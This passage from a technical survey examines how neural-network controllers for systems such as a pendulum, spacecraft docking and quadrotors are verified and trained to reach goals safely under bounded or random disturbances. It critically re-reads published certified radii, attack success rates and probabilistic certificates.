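Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect. However, both volumes include the obstacle, which accounts for about 19.7 m²·rad. Without it, NNV's volume is 3.6 to 4.1 times RoVer-CoRe's at every time, with no upward trend. NNV is clearly more pessimistic here, but the figures do not show that the gap widens. A tighter setting of NNV reduced the ratio at one second, with the obstacle included, from 2.38 to 2.04 but became impractical for longer times.

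The two results also differ in what they guarantee. NNV's sets are meant to contain every unsafe state, whereas RoVer-CoRe solves its equation on a grid with cells of about 0.2 m by 0.1 m by 0.06 rad. The solution approaches the true one as the cells shrink, but a standard grid solver does not bound the error for a given cell size. A state just outside the computed unsafe set could therefore still be unsafe, so a strict proof would need an extra margin for this error.

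## Training experiments: certified disturbance and success under attack

Most of the checks described so far start from a finished controller. A designer can also change the training so that the controller passes a stricter check. Wang and colleagues compared three such methods with ordinary certificate training on the pendulum and the docking task. For each method, they measured the largest disturbance they could certify and how often the controllers succeeded when a program attacked them.

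### Three training methods

All versions use the same kind of training and checking loop as Mandal and colleagues, again with the solver Marabou and a 12-hour limit. The certificate network V has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units.

The baseline also uses the penalty of Mandal and colleagues, without the extra margin. This penalty applies to any sampled state x for which V falls by less than ε in the undisturbed step from x to the next state x′.

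The first robust method replaces x′ in this penalty with a point within δ of it where V is high. The program finds this point by *projected gradient descent*. It starts somewhere in the box around x′, takes a small step in the direction that raises V fastest, moves back to the edge of the box if it has left it, and repeats. The search can stop at a local maximum of V that is not the highest in the box, so the penalty may be too small.

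The second method avoids the search by using a bound L on the Lipschitz constant of V. It requires V to fall by at least ε + Lδ in the undisturbed step, which ensures a fall of at least ε for every point in the box. The guarantee still covers only the sampled states x.

The third method keeps the baseline penalty and puts a cap on the Lipschitz constant itself. It adds

$$\max\Big(0,\; \prod_k \lVert W_k\rVert_2 - \text{cap}\Big),$$

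where ‖W_k‖₂ is the spectral norm of layer k of the certificate network. The cap applies only to the certificate, but it affects the policy too because the program trains both. In the docking task, the cap is 1 and V has to fall by 0.01 per step. Such a flat V can fall by 0.01 only if the state moves by at least 0.01 in the Euclidean norm. Without a cap, the network can satisfy the same requirement by making V steeper, even if the policy hardly moves the deputy.

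Wang and colleagues set ε to the largest fall that the baseline could learn, which was 0.005 for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking. They kept these values for the robust methods and searched for the strictest settings at which training still converged, which gave caps of 3 and 1. The adversarial method used shifts of up to 0.005 for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking, and the margin method used 0.001 and 0.01.

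### Certified radii

After training, Marabou checks whether the robust condition holds for a given δ, with V falling by at least 10⁻⁶. A binary search narrows the interval between a δ that passes and one that does not until the interval is shorter than 0.0001. Wang and colleagues report its lower end. They first published one result per method and then repeated the experiment five times. The table gives both, with standard deviations for the repeated runs.

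| Training | Pendulum, first result | Pendulum, five runs | Docking, first result | Docking, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0015 | 0.0042 ± 0.0012 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 ± 0.0009 |
| Adversarial points | 0.0078 | 0.0081 ± 0.0004 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 ± 0.0010 |
| Lipschitz margin | 0.0033 | 0.0062 ± 0.0022 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 ± 0.0016 |
| Lipschitz cap | 0.0084 | 0.0072 ± 0.0017 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 |

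The improvement of "up to 4.6 times" reported in the abstract is the increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084 for the pendulum, which makes the new radius 5.6 times the old one. Over five runs, however, the cap raises the average only from 0.0042 to 0.0072, or 1.7 times the baseline average. The first baseline result, 0.0015, was unusually poor. It is more than two standard deviations below the five-run average. No member of a set of five numbers can be that far from the set's average, so this result must come from a separate run.

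The repeated runs also change the ranking for the pendulum. Adversarial training has the highest average and varies least, although its lead over the cap is small compared with the spread of the cap's results. The improvement is much clearer for docking, where the cap raises the average by a factor of 1.9 and the difference is more than six times the standard deviation of either group.

A larger certified radius can come from a better policy or from a certificate that fits the policy better. The experiment cannot separate these two causes because the program changes both networks. Freezing the baseline policies and training new certificates for them could separate the two.

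### Success under attack

The attack again uses projected gradient descent, choosing each shift to make V as large as possible at the next state. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe set. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 starts from the initial set, excluding those already in the goal, and averaged the success rates of two trained models per method. They also tested random shifts, drawn uniformly at each step.

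| Training | Pendulum, attack 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.01 | Pendulum, random 0.05 | Docking, attack 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Docking, random 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 41% | 39% | 100% | 100% | 41% | 34% | 100% |
| Adversarial points | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 17% | 100% |
| Lipschitz margin | 78% | 68% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Lipschitz cap | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

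The random test does not distinguish the methods. The baseline pendulum controllers succeed in every run under random shifts of up to 0.05, but in only 39% of runs under attacks a fifth as large. Random shifts mostly cancel out. For example, with the hand-made feedback u = −0.2θ − 0.0125ω, random shifts of up to 0.05 give the pendulum a standard deviation of only about 0.06 rad in angle and 0.2 rad/s in velocity. Once the motion has settled, the pendulum is inside the goal at roughly two steps out of three, so it will almost certainly enter the goal within 200 steps.

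The robust methods usually do better than the baseline under attack. The exception is adversarial training for docking, which succeeds in 17% of runs at an attack size of 0.05, against 34% for the baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training's known weakness in generalising to perturbations larger than those used in training. This is plausible, because the attack is five times as large as the training shifts. But for the pendulum, adversarial training gives the best result under an attack twice as large as the shifts it was trained on.

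Averaging over two models can also hide large differences between them. The baseline's 39%, for example, could come from one controller that succeeds in 78% of runs and another that always fails. With 10,000 starts, the sampling error for a given model is about half a percentage point, but a third model might behave quite differently.

The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the attack on each controller uses that controller's own certificate, V. If V poorly identifies dangerous states, the attack is weak, which gives the controller an advantage. Attacking all the controllers with a method that does not use V would remove this advantage.

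### The tolerance between proof and attack

A controller's true tolerance is the limit on shift size below which it succeeds from every start and under every sequence of shifts. A certificate gives a lower bound on this tolerance, since it proves that the controller handles shifts up to the certified radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because one failing run with shifts of size at most δ disproves robustness for δ and every larger limit. A failed attack gives no bound, because another attack might succeed.

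For docking, the cap gives a certified radius of 0.0172, and attacks first cause failures at 0.05. If the certified controller is among those that failed, its tolerance lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of about three. For the baseline, the certified radius is 0.0094 and failures first occur at 0.03. Both tested baseline models must have failed in some runs, because their average success rate is 41% and would be at least 50% if one of them always succeeded.

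These upper bounds have a weakness, because a run also counts as a failure if it takes more than 200 steps. Definition 4.1 has no deadline, and the certificates allow far later arrivals. The published rates do not separate late runs from unsafe ones. A late run disproves robustness only if the opponent can provably keep the system out of the goal forever.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows this for the pendulum. Suppose the opponent adds 0.01 to the angle and subtracts 0.01 from the velocity at every step. Without the disturbance, the angle changes by 0.05 times the new velocity, so a new velocity of −0.2 rad/s cancels the opponent's shift and the angle stays constant. The opponent also lowers the velocity to −0.21, just outside the goal. If, at some angle, the policy would change the velocity from −0.21 to −0.2, the opponent can keep the pendulum at that angle and a velocity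 of −0.21 forever.

Such an angle exists for any continuous policy that pushes the pendulum back firmly enough from both sides. At a velocity of −0.21 and an angle of 0.3 rad, the next velocity must be below −0.2, because otherwise the shift keeps the angle from falling. At −0.3 rad, the policy should push the other way, so the next velocity is above −0.2. Since the policy is continuous, the next velocity is exactly −0.2 at some angle in between, which is 0.038 rad for the hand-made feedback. This state is in the initial set, so the controller is not robust for δ = 0.01. The same argument works for every δ above 0.2/21, or about 0.0095.

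ReLU networks are continuous, so this limit applies to all the pendulum controllers that push back in this way. For these controllers, a certified radius of 0.0084 is already 88% of the largest possible tolerance, so better training can add little. A policy that switches abruptly can exceed the limit. For example, it could aim for a velocity of −0.67 rad/s while the angle is above 0.17 rad, +0.67 rad/s while the angle is below −0.17 rad, and zero in between. This works from every start for δ = 0.03, because the policy never produces the velocity at which the opponent could hold the pendulum. The docking goal allows any velocity, so the limit does not apply to docking.

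Wang and colleagues' attack is probably not the strongest possible, since it looks only one step ahead. Suppose one shift leads to a state with V = 0.9, from which the policy recovers easily, and another leads to a state with V = 0.8, from which the next shift can push the system into the unsafe set. The attack chooses the first shift because V is higher there, so it misses the failure.

One of their own results shows this weakness. A docking controller trained with a smaller required fall succeeded in 10.9% of runs under attacks of up to 0.03 and in 12.1% under attacks of up to 0.05. Against an optimal opponent, the controller's success rate could not rise with the larger bound, because every shift of up to 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. A stronger attack would optimise several shifts together. For the pendulum, which has only two state variables, one could also run the backward recursion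 for W(k) on a grid and find nearly all the starting states from which an opponent can win.

### Changing the settings

Wang and colleagues also varied four settings of the cap method on the docking task. A round is one pass through the loop of training and checking. Every controller that finished training succeeded in all runs under attacks of 0.01, so the table leaves out those results.

| Setting | Value | Rounds | Certified radius | Success at 0.03 | Success at 0.05 |
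|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz cap | 0.8 | did not converge | – | – | – |
| | 1 | 3 | 0.015 | 100% | 85% |
| | 2 | 6 | 0.013 | 100% | 45% |
| | 3 | 6 | 0.013 | 100% | 54% |
| Required fall ε | 0.01 | 4 | 0.012 | 100% | 45% |
| | 0.005 | 9 | 0.010 | 83% | 9.7% |
| | 0.001 | 7 | 0.003 | 10.9% | 12.1% |
| Weight of the cap penalty | 0.5 | 8 | 0.013 | 83% | 16% |
| | 1 | 4 | 0.013 | 100% | 45% |
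| | 5 | 6 | 0.010 | 100% | 31% |
| | 10 | 8 | 0.015 | 100% | 47% |
| | 20 | 8 | 0.015 | 100% | 22% |
| Weight of counterexamples | 100 | 4 | 0.013 | 100% | 45% |
| | 500 | 5 | 0.013 | 100% | 35% |
| | 1000 | 4 | 0.014 | 100% | 23% |

The required fall has the clearest effect. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the certified radius to a quarter. If the cap stays the same, the Lipschitz shortcut ε_r/L would predict a reduction to a tenth, so the solver again certifies a larger radius than the shortcut does.

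Most of the other differences in certified radius are too small to interpret. In the five repeated docking runs with a cap of 1, the radius had a standard deviation of 0.0012, and many entries here differ by no more than 0.002. Four rows have the same success rates, 100% and 45%, and presumably describe the same default settings, yet their radii and numbers of rounds do not all agree. Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher weight on counterexamples speeds up training, but training took 4, 5 and 4 rounds, which does not support this.

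With a cap of 0.8, training did not converge within 12 hours, so a cap of 1 seems close to the practical limit of this method for docking. A certificate flat enough to meet the 0.8 cap may still exist, since the search can fail for other reasons. The cap of 1 also gives the best result under attacks of 0.05.

The certified radius poorly predicts how a controller performs under disturbances well above it. The controller with a cap of 1 and the one with a penalty weight of 20 both have a certified radius of 0.015, but under attacks of 0.05, the first succeeds in 85% of runs and the second in 22%. An engineer who expects occasional disturbances above the certified radius should therefore test the controller against them separately.

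The experiment uses small networks on two simulated systems with known equations, one with two state variables and the other with four. It shows that training can roughly double the certified radius on such systems. There is too little evidence to prefer one method, since adversarial training has the best average on one system and the cap has the best on the other. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger systems, where the solver may not finish within 12 hours.

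### Training on sets instead of points

Counterexamples and adversarial points are single states, but a verifier has to bound a network over whole regions. A network can pass at every point tested and still be hard to verify, so several studies compute bounds over regions during training.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, divide the state space into boxes and bound the worst violation of the certificate condition in each box. Training reduces these bounds. If a bound does not rule out violations in a box, the program splits the box in two along the coordinate that reduces the penalty most. They compare this method with one by Yang and colleagues, which uses the same network designs but trains on counterexamples found by projected gradient descent.

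The paper's largest system is a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor whose controller must estimate its state from measurements, which gives eight variables. The new method proved convergence from a region with 164 times the volume of the comparison method's, and the final proof took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9. In eight dimensions, a factor of 164 is less than a doubling in each direction. The proven region is only about 0.1% of the box under study. Most of the time saved comes from reusing the boxes from training. Without them, the proof had not finished after 12 hours, although its region was far larger than the comparison method's.

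The model used by Shi and colleagues has no disturbance. Their condition requires V to fall at each step by a fixed fraction κ of its current value, all the way to a single target point. Persistent shifts make this impossible, as they do for the condition of Dawson and colleagues. If the target were instead a goal region outside which V is at least v, the Lipschitz shortcut would give a disturbance radius of κv/L. Shi and colleagues suggest that their method could train for other properties, and the robust condition would be an obvious candidate.

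*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to errors in observation. At each step, the program takes all observations within a given distance of the true state and computes a set containing every action the policy could choose for them. The training penalty grows with the size of this set, so the policy learns to react similarly to similar observations. One variant also penalises the range of values that a second network, the critic, assigns to these actions.

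The experiments compared set-trained controllers with controllers from standard training and three kinds of adversarial training, using five random seeds. The measure of robustness was a reward that the controller is guaranteed to exceed, computed from reachable sets. The set-trained controllers could be verified for observation errors up to 9 times as large as those for the other controllers. On a navigation task, CORA took 2 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and 423 seconds to verify the standard one. These times nearly match those from the 2026 competition, so both results probably describe the same pair of controllers and should not count as independent. NNV, which was not in that competition, verified only the set-trained controller.

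### Attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers

The three adversarial methods in this comparison attack the observation. The first uses a simple method to find a harmful error, the second follows a gradient, and the third, from Zhang and colleagues' work on state-adversarial decision processes, searches for the observation that changes the action most. Controllers trained against the first two attacks did better than standard controllers when Wendl and colleagues tested them under those attacks, but their guaranteed reward was no higher.

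Adversarial training may still have given protection beyond the attacks it used. The guaranteed reward comes from an over-approximation, so it can be low either because the controller is fragile or because the computed sets are too large. The true worst-case reward lies between the guaranteed reward and the lowest reward found by an attack, but where it lies in that range is still unknown for the adversarially trained controllers.

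Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with adversarial training nearly doubling the certified radius for the pendulum. The results may differ because the adversaries attacked different things. Wang and colleagues' program searched for violations of the same one-step condition that Marabou later checked. It searched a small two- or four-dimensional box, where a gradient search is likely to come close to the worst point. Wendl and colleagues trained against attacks on the reward and then used sets to verify many steps. Adversarial training seems more likely to help certification when the attack targets the condition the verifier checks.

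### Smaller reachable sets and built-in safety

Training can also penalise the size of the reachable set over many steps. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) add the widths of the computed sets over a simulated run and penalise the logarithm of one plus this sum. They start with short runs and lengthen them gradually, because the computed sets are initially so large that long runs would destabilise training. On 1,000 test cases, the resulting sets were much smaller than with ordinary training, while prediction and tracking were only slightly worse.

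They then used the trained models to plan a quadrotor flight and a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. With small or no disturbances, all versions succeeded about equally often. With large ones, a planner that used the new models and also penalised large reachable sets succeeded most often, and ordinary planning with ordinary models did much worse. But the training penalty covers uncertainty only in the starting state, so the success under continuing disturbances is an experimental result. Long runs also remain difficult. For the quadrotor controller, the median ratio of the computed volume to a volume estimated from samples rose from 1.9 to 18.6 when the run was five times as long, even excluding runs whose computed volume was infinite.

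*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains policies for verified safety in systems where a neural network also models the dynamics. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, including Wu and Vorobeychik, 2026) allows for errors in the learned model. Its training increases the number of steps for which safety can be shown with a chosen probability. The specification covers avoiding unsafe states, while reaching a destination is only part of the reward.

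An older approach, from Sun and Shoukry's *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021), guarantees safety during training itself. It uses the fact that a ReLU network is a linear formula on each region of the state space. The method divides both the states and the possible formulas into cells and computes which formulas could lead to an obstacle. During training, it adjusts the network's weights so that the network uses only safe formulas. It cannot enforce reaching the goal in the same way, so it chooses formulas that may lead there, trains the network, checks it, and repeats if the check fails. The paper's model contains no disturbance either.

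### The cost in ordinary performance

All of Wang and colleagues' controllers provably reach the goal when there is no disturbance, since a certificate for a positive δ also covers δ = 0. They do not report arrival times or fuel use, so we cannot tell whether robustness made the controllers slower or less efficient. Wendl and colleagues found that their most robust controller for a quadrotor that moves only vertically climbs more slowly and reaches its goal later. Robust controllers like this one can also earn less reward than standard ones when observation errors are small or absent.

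The kind of disturbance probably matters here. A policy that reacts weakly to its observations is less affected by errors in them, but it tends to act slowly. When the disturbance shifts the state instead, larger movements help because, as noted for certificates, every step has to be longer than δ. For example, a docking controller with a certified radius of 0.0172 cannot let the deputy coast towards the chief at less than about 1.7 cm/s.

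## Sampled trajectories, probability bounds and trials on robots

The baseline pendulum controllers succeeded in every run under random shifts and failed in most runs under attacks a fifth as large. Random runs therefore cannot establish robustness in the sense of Definition 4.1, but engineers can use them to bound how often a controller fails under random disturbances. These runs don't require the system's equations, so they can be done on a real robot as well as in simulation.

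### What successful runs prove

Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction q of all runs. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then (1 − q)^N, which is below 5% whenever

$$q > 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N} .$$

After N successes and no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. For N = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, so a fleet could still have about 300 failures in a million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

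The conclusion holds only for the distribution that produced the starting states and the shifts. For example, suppose a system starts at y = 0 and follows y′ = 0.9y + d, where the shift d satisfies |d| ≤ 0.01, and is unsafe when |y| reaches 0.09. An opponent who always picks d = 0.01 makes the system unsafe at step 22. If each d is independent and uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, the shifts mostly cancel, and y has a standard deviation of about 0.013. A standard tail bound then shows that the probability of a failure within 200 steps is below one in 20 million.

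Ten thousand random runs of this system would almost certainly all succeed. The tester could correctly conclude that random shifts cause at most 0.03% of runs to fail, yet the opponent would still make every run fail. More random runs would hardly help, since even a billion would produce fewer than 50 failures on average.

### Certificates for random disturbances

If the distribution of the disturbances is known, a certificate can replace the sampling. Žikelić and colleagues use a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, named after the term for a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. For a success probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies

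$$\begin{aligned} V(x) &\le 1 && \text{for every } x\in X_I,\\ V(x) &\ge \tfrac{1}{1-p} && \text{for every } x\in X_U,\\ \mathbb{E}[V(x')] &\le V(x)-\varepsilon && \text{for every } x\notin X_G \text{ with } V(x)\le \tfrac{1}{1-p}. \end{aligned}$$

Here x′ is the random next state. The robust condition of Wang and colleagues requires V to fall for every shift in the ball, whereas this condition allows V to rise for some shifts if it falls enough for the others.

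We can derive the bound by following V along a trajectory until the system reaches the goal, where we set V to zero, or V reaches 1/(1 − p). The expected value of V never rises along the way, so its expected final value is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. If V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability q, these trajectories alone contribute at least q/(1 − p) to the expected final value. Hence q/(1 − p) ≤ 1, so q ≤ 1 − p.

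The remaining trajectories must reach the goal. V decreases by at least ε per step on average and cannot become negative, so the process stops after at most 1/ε steps on average. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. The theorem does not include a deadline, but one follows from the same argument. The chance that the process is still running after k steps is at most 1/(εk), so the system arrives within k steps with probability at least p − 1/(εk).

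The choice of V affects how tight the bound is. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1, has its goal at 0 and is unsafe at 4. Each step lowers it by 1 with probability 3/4 and raises it by 1 otherwise. The function V(n) = n gives a lower bound of 75% on the probability of success. The steeper function V(n) = (2.9ⁿ − 1)/1.9 is also 1 at the start but is 36.7 at the unsafe state, and it gives a lower bound of 97.3%. The exact probability is 97.5%. An opponent who chose the direction of each step could drive the counter to the unsafe state in three steps, so no V can meet the robust condition.

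Žikelić and colleagues train V and the policy in a loop of learning and checking. The expected value of a neural network has no simple formula, so the checker divides the range of disturbances into intervals, bounds V on each and weights the bounds by their probabilities. It does this only at the points of a grid with spacing τ. To cover the states in between, it requires V to fall on average by more than τK, where

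$$K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big)$$

and the L's are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. If all three are 2, K is 14, and a spacing of 0.001 requires an average fall of 0.014.

The table gives the highest probabilities that could be proved. The comparison method trains a certificate for arrival alone, then calculates the implied safety bound.

| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Arrival first, safety afterwards |
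|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | failed |

A second experiment started from policies with a fifth as much initial training. The loop found no certificate when these policies stayed fixed. When it could also change the policy, it proved success probabilities of at least 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but again failed for the pendulum. The 96.7% bound is higher than the figure in the table, although the initial policy had less training. The proven bounds therefore depend partly on how well the search goes, and the true success rates may be much higher.

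The pendulum's 92.1% allows a failure probability of up to 7.9%, whereas 10,000 successful simulations would limit it to 0.03% with 95% confidence. Simulation can therefore give a much tighter bound when the distribution is known. The certificate, however, holds for each starting state separately, has no time limit and does not depend on whether a sample is representative.

### Weaker assumptions and a missing condition

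These certificates assume that the disturbance never pushes the system out of the region on which V is defined. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that many systems have no such bounded region. Gaussian noise, for example, can occasionally produce a shift of any size. One remedy is to treat every state outside the region as unsafe and set V to at least 1/(1 − p) there.

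They compare this certificate with several others. One uses two functions, the first to bound the chance of ever leaving the safe set and the second to prove progress towards the goal. It proves nothing if noise eventually drives every trajectory out of the safe set, even when most trajectories reach the goal long before. Another condition avoids this problem. It needs a bounded function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 on unsafe states, with

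$$h(x) \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(x')]$$

at all other states, for some λ between 0 and 1. Since h must grow on average by a factor of 1/λ per step but is bounded, trajectories that never finish contribute nothing in the end. The final value is at most 1 for a success and at most 0 for a failure, so its average cannot exceed the success probability. For a single starting state, such an h exists for every p below the true probability.

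In one of their examples, each step adds a random shift of up to 0.1 to one coordinate, and the system must stay within distance 1 of the origin. They could not prove even a 15% probability of success with the two-function condition, but proved 65% using the condition with λ. By simple arithmetic, an opponent who chooses the shifts within the same limit can push this system out of the safe set in three steps.

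These results used polynomials for h. Convex optimisation can find these quickly when the closed loop is also polynomial, but a closed loop with a ReLU policy is not polynomial. Cao and colleagues also tried small neural networks as certificates, but found none for this example within ten rounds of training and checking.

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a different function for each number of remaining steps. R(x, i) is roughly a lower bound on the probability of success from x within i steps. It is zero for unsafe states, at most 1 in the goal and, when no steps remain, zero everywhere outside the goal. At other states it may not exceed the expected value of R(x′, i − 1). Small allowances α_i and β_i relax these conditions, because a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the goal.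 If R(x, H) is at least γ on the initial set, the probability of success within H steps is at least

$$\gamma - \Big(\alpha_H + \sum_{i=1}^{H}\beta_i\Big).$$

This resembles the backward recursion for W(k), with probabilities instead of sets. The separate functions allow a tighter bound but multiply the worst-case computing time by (H + 1)³, or about a million for 100 steps.

Mazouz and colleagues also give a version with one function for all times, but its conditions as printed are not sufficient. A counterexample is a system that never moves and whose initial set is some distance from both the goal and the unsafe set. If R is 1 on the initial set and falls continuously to zero at the unsafe set, it meets every condition without any allowance. The theorem then gives a success probability of 1, although the system never reaches the goal. The missing requirement is that R be small outside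 the goal when no steps remain. The version without a deadline could be fixed by adding the factor λ from Cao and colleagues' condition, or by proving separately that the system cannot stay outside both the goal and the unsafe set forever.

### Error bounds learned from data

Ma and colleagues do not assume that the dynamics or the distribution is known. They train a neural network to predict the system's motion and use *conformal prediction* to measure its errors. The simplest version is to record the prediction errors in n new cases, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. The error in another case from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest error.

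Ma and colleagues compare the predicted state at each step t with the state the system reaches at that step. The resulting threshold is the radius of a region around the prediction. It already includes the growth of earlier errors, which reachability tools usually calculate from a bound on the error of one step. A starting state passes the check if none of these regions overlaps the unsafe set.

The thresholds must hold for all K steps at once. One method allows an error rate of α/K at each step. With 1,000 calibration runs, it works for at most 100 steps, because a longer horizon requires a rank above 1,000. For 50 steps, the threshold is the second-largest of the 1,000 calibration errors. The other method gives each run a single score, the largest of its weighted errors, and uses 100 of the 1,000 runs to choose the weights. In most of the experiments, the two methods gave nearly the same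 result.

Ma and colleagues then check 2,000 new starting states. If a share s of them passes, their theorem gives the lower bound

$$\left(s-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\zeta)$$

for the probability of staying safe, with N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05. With these settings the bound cannot exceed 0.83, even if every start passes.

The tests covered seven simulated settings, including cart-poles, drones and a navigation task with 72 dimensions. On the cart-pole, the method gave a high bound for at least 50 steps, while none of five other training methods gave a useful bound beyond 20 steps, or one second. Two of the other methods gave good bounds for drones, but only because their drones had learned to hover in place, which is enough to avoid obstacles.

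The theorem assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − α from every fixed starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. If the model is accurate from 90% of the starts and badly wrong from the other 10%, the prediction regions may miss the true trajectory from every start in the second group. A bound that requires only average coverage subtracts the error rate instead of multiplying by 1 − α. When every start passes, this bound gives 0.87, compared with 0.83 from the published formula. It is higher only because the published formula also multiplies by 0.95, which treats the confidence in the sample as part of the success probability.

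The new runs must also come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A retrained policy, a worn motor or stronger wind changes that distribution, and the guarantees for the old thresholds no longer hold.

### Reachable sets fast enough for planning

Shen and Chou presented their work on parallel reachability at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Their tool, DiffReach, computes over-approximations quickly enough for a robot to use them while it moves.

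The tool stores each set as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus an error interval. This is a Taylor model of fixed size, which suits graphics processors. To pass the set through a network, the tool bounds the network above and below by linear functions with the same slope. For example, a ReLU with input x between −h and h lies between x/2 and x/2 + h/2. The output is therefore also a linear function plus an interval, and it keeps its dependence on the initial state. Similar tools convert the set to a box at this step and lose that dependence.

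For the physical motion between controller updates, DiffReach picks a candidate error interval and substitutes it into the integral form of the equations. If the result lies inside the candidate interval, the interval is valid and the tool can tighten it. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger one.

On a randomly initialised network, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as a standard implementation of the underlying bounding method, but its sets were slightly larger. On a quadrotor with known equations, DiffReach took about as long as immrax, which returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced DiffReach's computed volume by 70% and increased its computation time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

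The largest test involved six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, each pulled towards the centre of the group as if by a spring. The initial positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05. Computing the sets for two seconds of flight took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled trajectories. A box in the 36 uncertain variables has about 69 billion corners, so the samples probably miss the extremes and the true excess is likely smaller.

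A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The computed ranges for the position of its tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled ones, and splitting into 512 pieces reduced this to about 1.5 times. In the long quadrotor runs, splitting lowered the ratio of computed to sampled volume from 18.6 to 6.2, and the share of runs with infinite sets from 42% to 24%.

The planner is a model predictive controller that samples many sequences of actions, computes the reachable sets for each and penalizes those whose sets are too large or overlap an unsafe region. In the T-pushing task, a cylinder must push a T-shaped object to a target while keeping the object out of a forbidden area. A planner without reachable sets once placed the cylinder too close to the object, and the cylinder touched it by accident. The planner could not recover. In the other task, a quadrotor flies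 around a spherical obstacle.

These sets do not prove that the robot will succeed. The penalty discourages unsafe plans but does not exclude them. Like the sets used in training, these sets cover errors only in the starting state. They also describe the behavior of a learned model. For the quadrotor planner, that model contains only the three position coordinates, although a real quadrotor's next position also depends on its velocity and tilt. Shen and Chou suggest adding measured error bounds, for example from conformal prediction, to account for such differences between the model and the robot.

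### Trials on hardware

On a Kuka robot arm, the T-pushing planner made about ten plans per second, or five when it also used gradients to improve the best plan. Shen and Chou show one run and call the hardware evaluation qualitative. The run shows that the computation is fast enough, but a single success is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95%. The 50 successful drone flights of Li and colleagues give an upper limit of about 6%, ignoring the crashes they excluded.

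An older trial shows how a verified model can differ from the real world. In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained a dozen networks to steer a small car using LiDAR, which measures distances along many laser rays. Verification could handle about 40 rays, compared with 1,081 in a typical scan. On the real car, verification predicted safe driving well where the surroundings resembled the model. But reflective surfaces deflected some rays, so the scan showed open space where there was a wall.

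A disturbance radius large enough to include a reading of 5 m instead of 1 m would also allow every other ray to be wrong by 4 m, and no controller could pass such a check. A better model would let a few rays fail completely and keep the others accurate.

### Where the disturbance radius comes from

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either picked the disturbance radius or searched for the largest one they could certify. Neither approach shows whether real disturbances stay below that radius. Wang and colleagues' best certified radius for the pendulum, 0.0084, barely covers the torque error of 0.001 in the earlier example, and it does not cover a pendulum 5% heavier than its model.

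To estimate δ for a real system, one can record the state and control input at many steps, compute the next state from the model and measure how far it is from the recorded one. The largest of n such differences is a natural choice for δ. If the differences are independent and come from one distribution, a new difference exceeds δ with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 recorded steps, the chance of at least one larger shift in a run of 200 steps is at most 2%. A proof for every shift up to δ then guarantees success in at least 98% of runs, on average over possible recordings. Sensor noise also affects the recorded differences, so this method may overestimate the shifts of the true state.

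### Disturbances outside the model

A shift larger than δ does not always ruin a certificate's guarantee. Suppose that V has Lipschitz constant L and meets the robust condition for δ, and that one shift has size δ′ > δ. Then

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t)-\varepsilon+L(\delta'-\delta).$$

If the new value of V is still at most β, the proof applies again from the new state, and the system succeeds as long as later shifts stay within δ. For the hand-made pendulum certificate, an undisturbed step multiplies V by 0.894, and a shift of δ′ in both coordinates adds at most 5.12δ′. From a state with V = 1, a step with a single shift of 0.1 therefore gives a V of at most 1.41, which is below β = 1.54. This shift is 27 times the radius from the Lipschitz shortcut.

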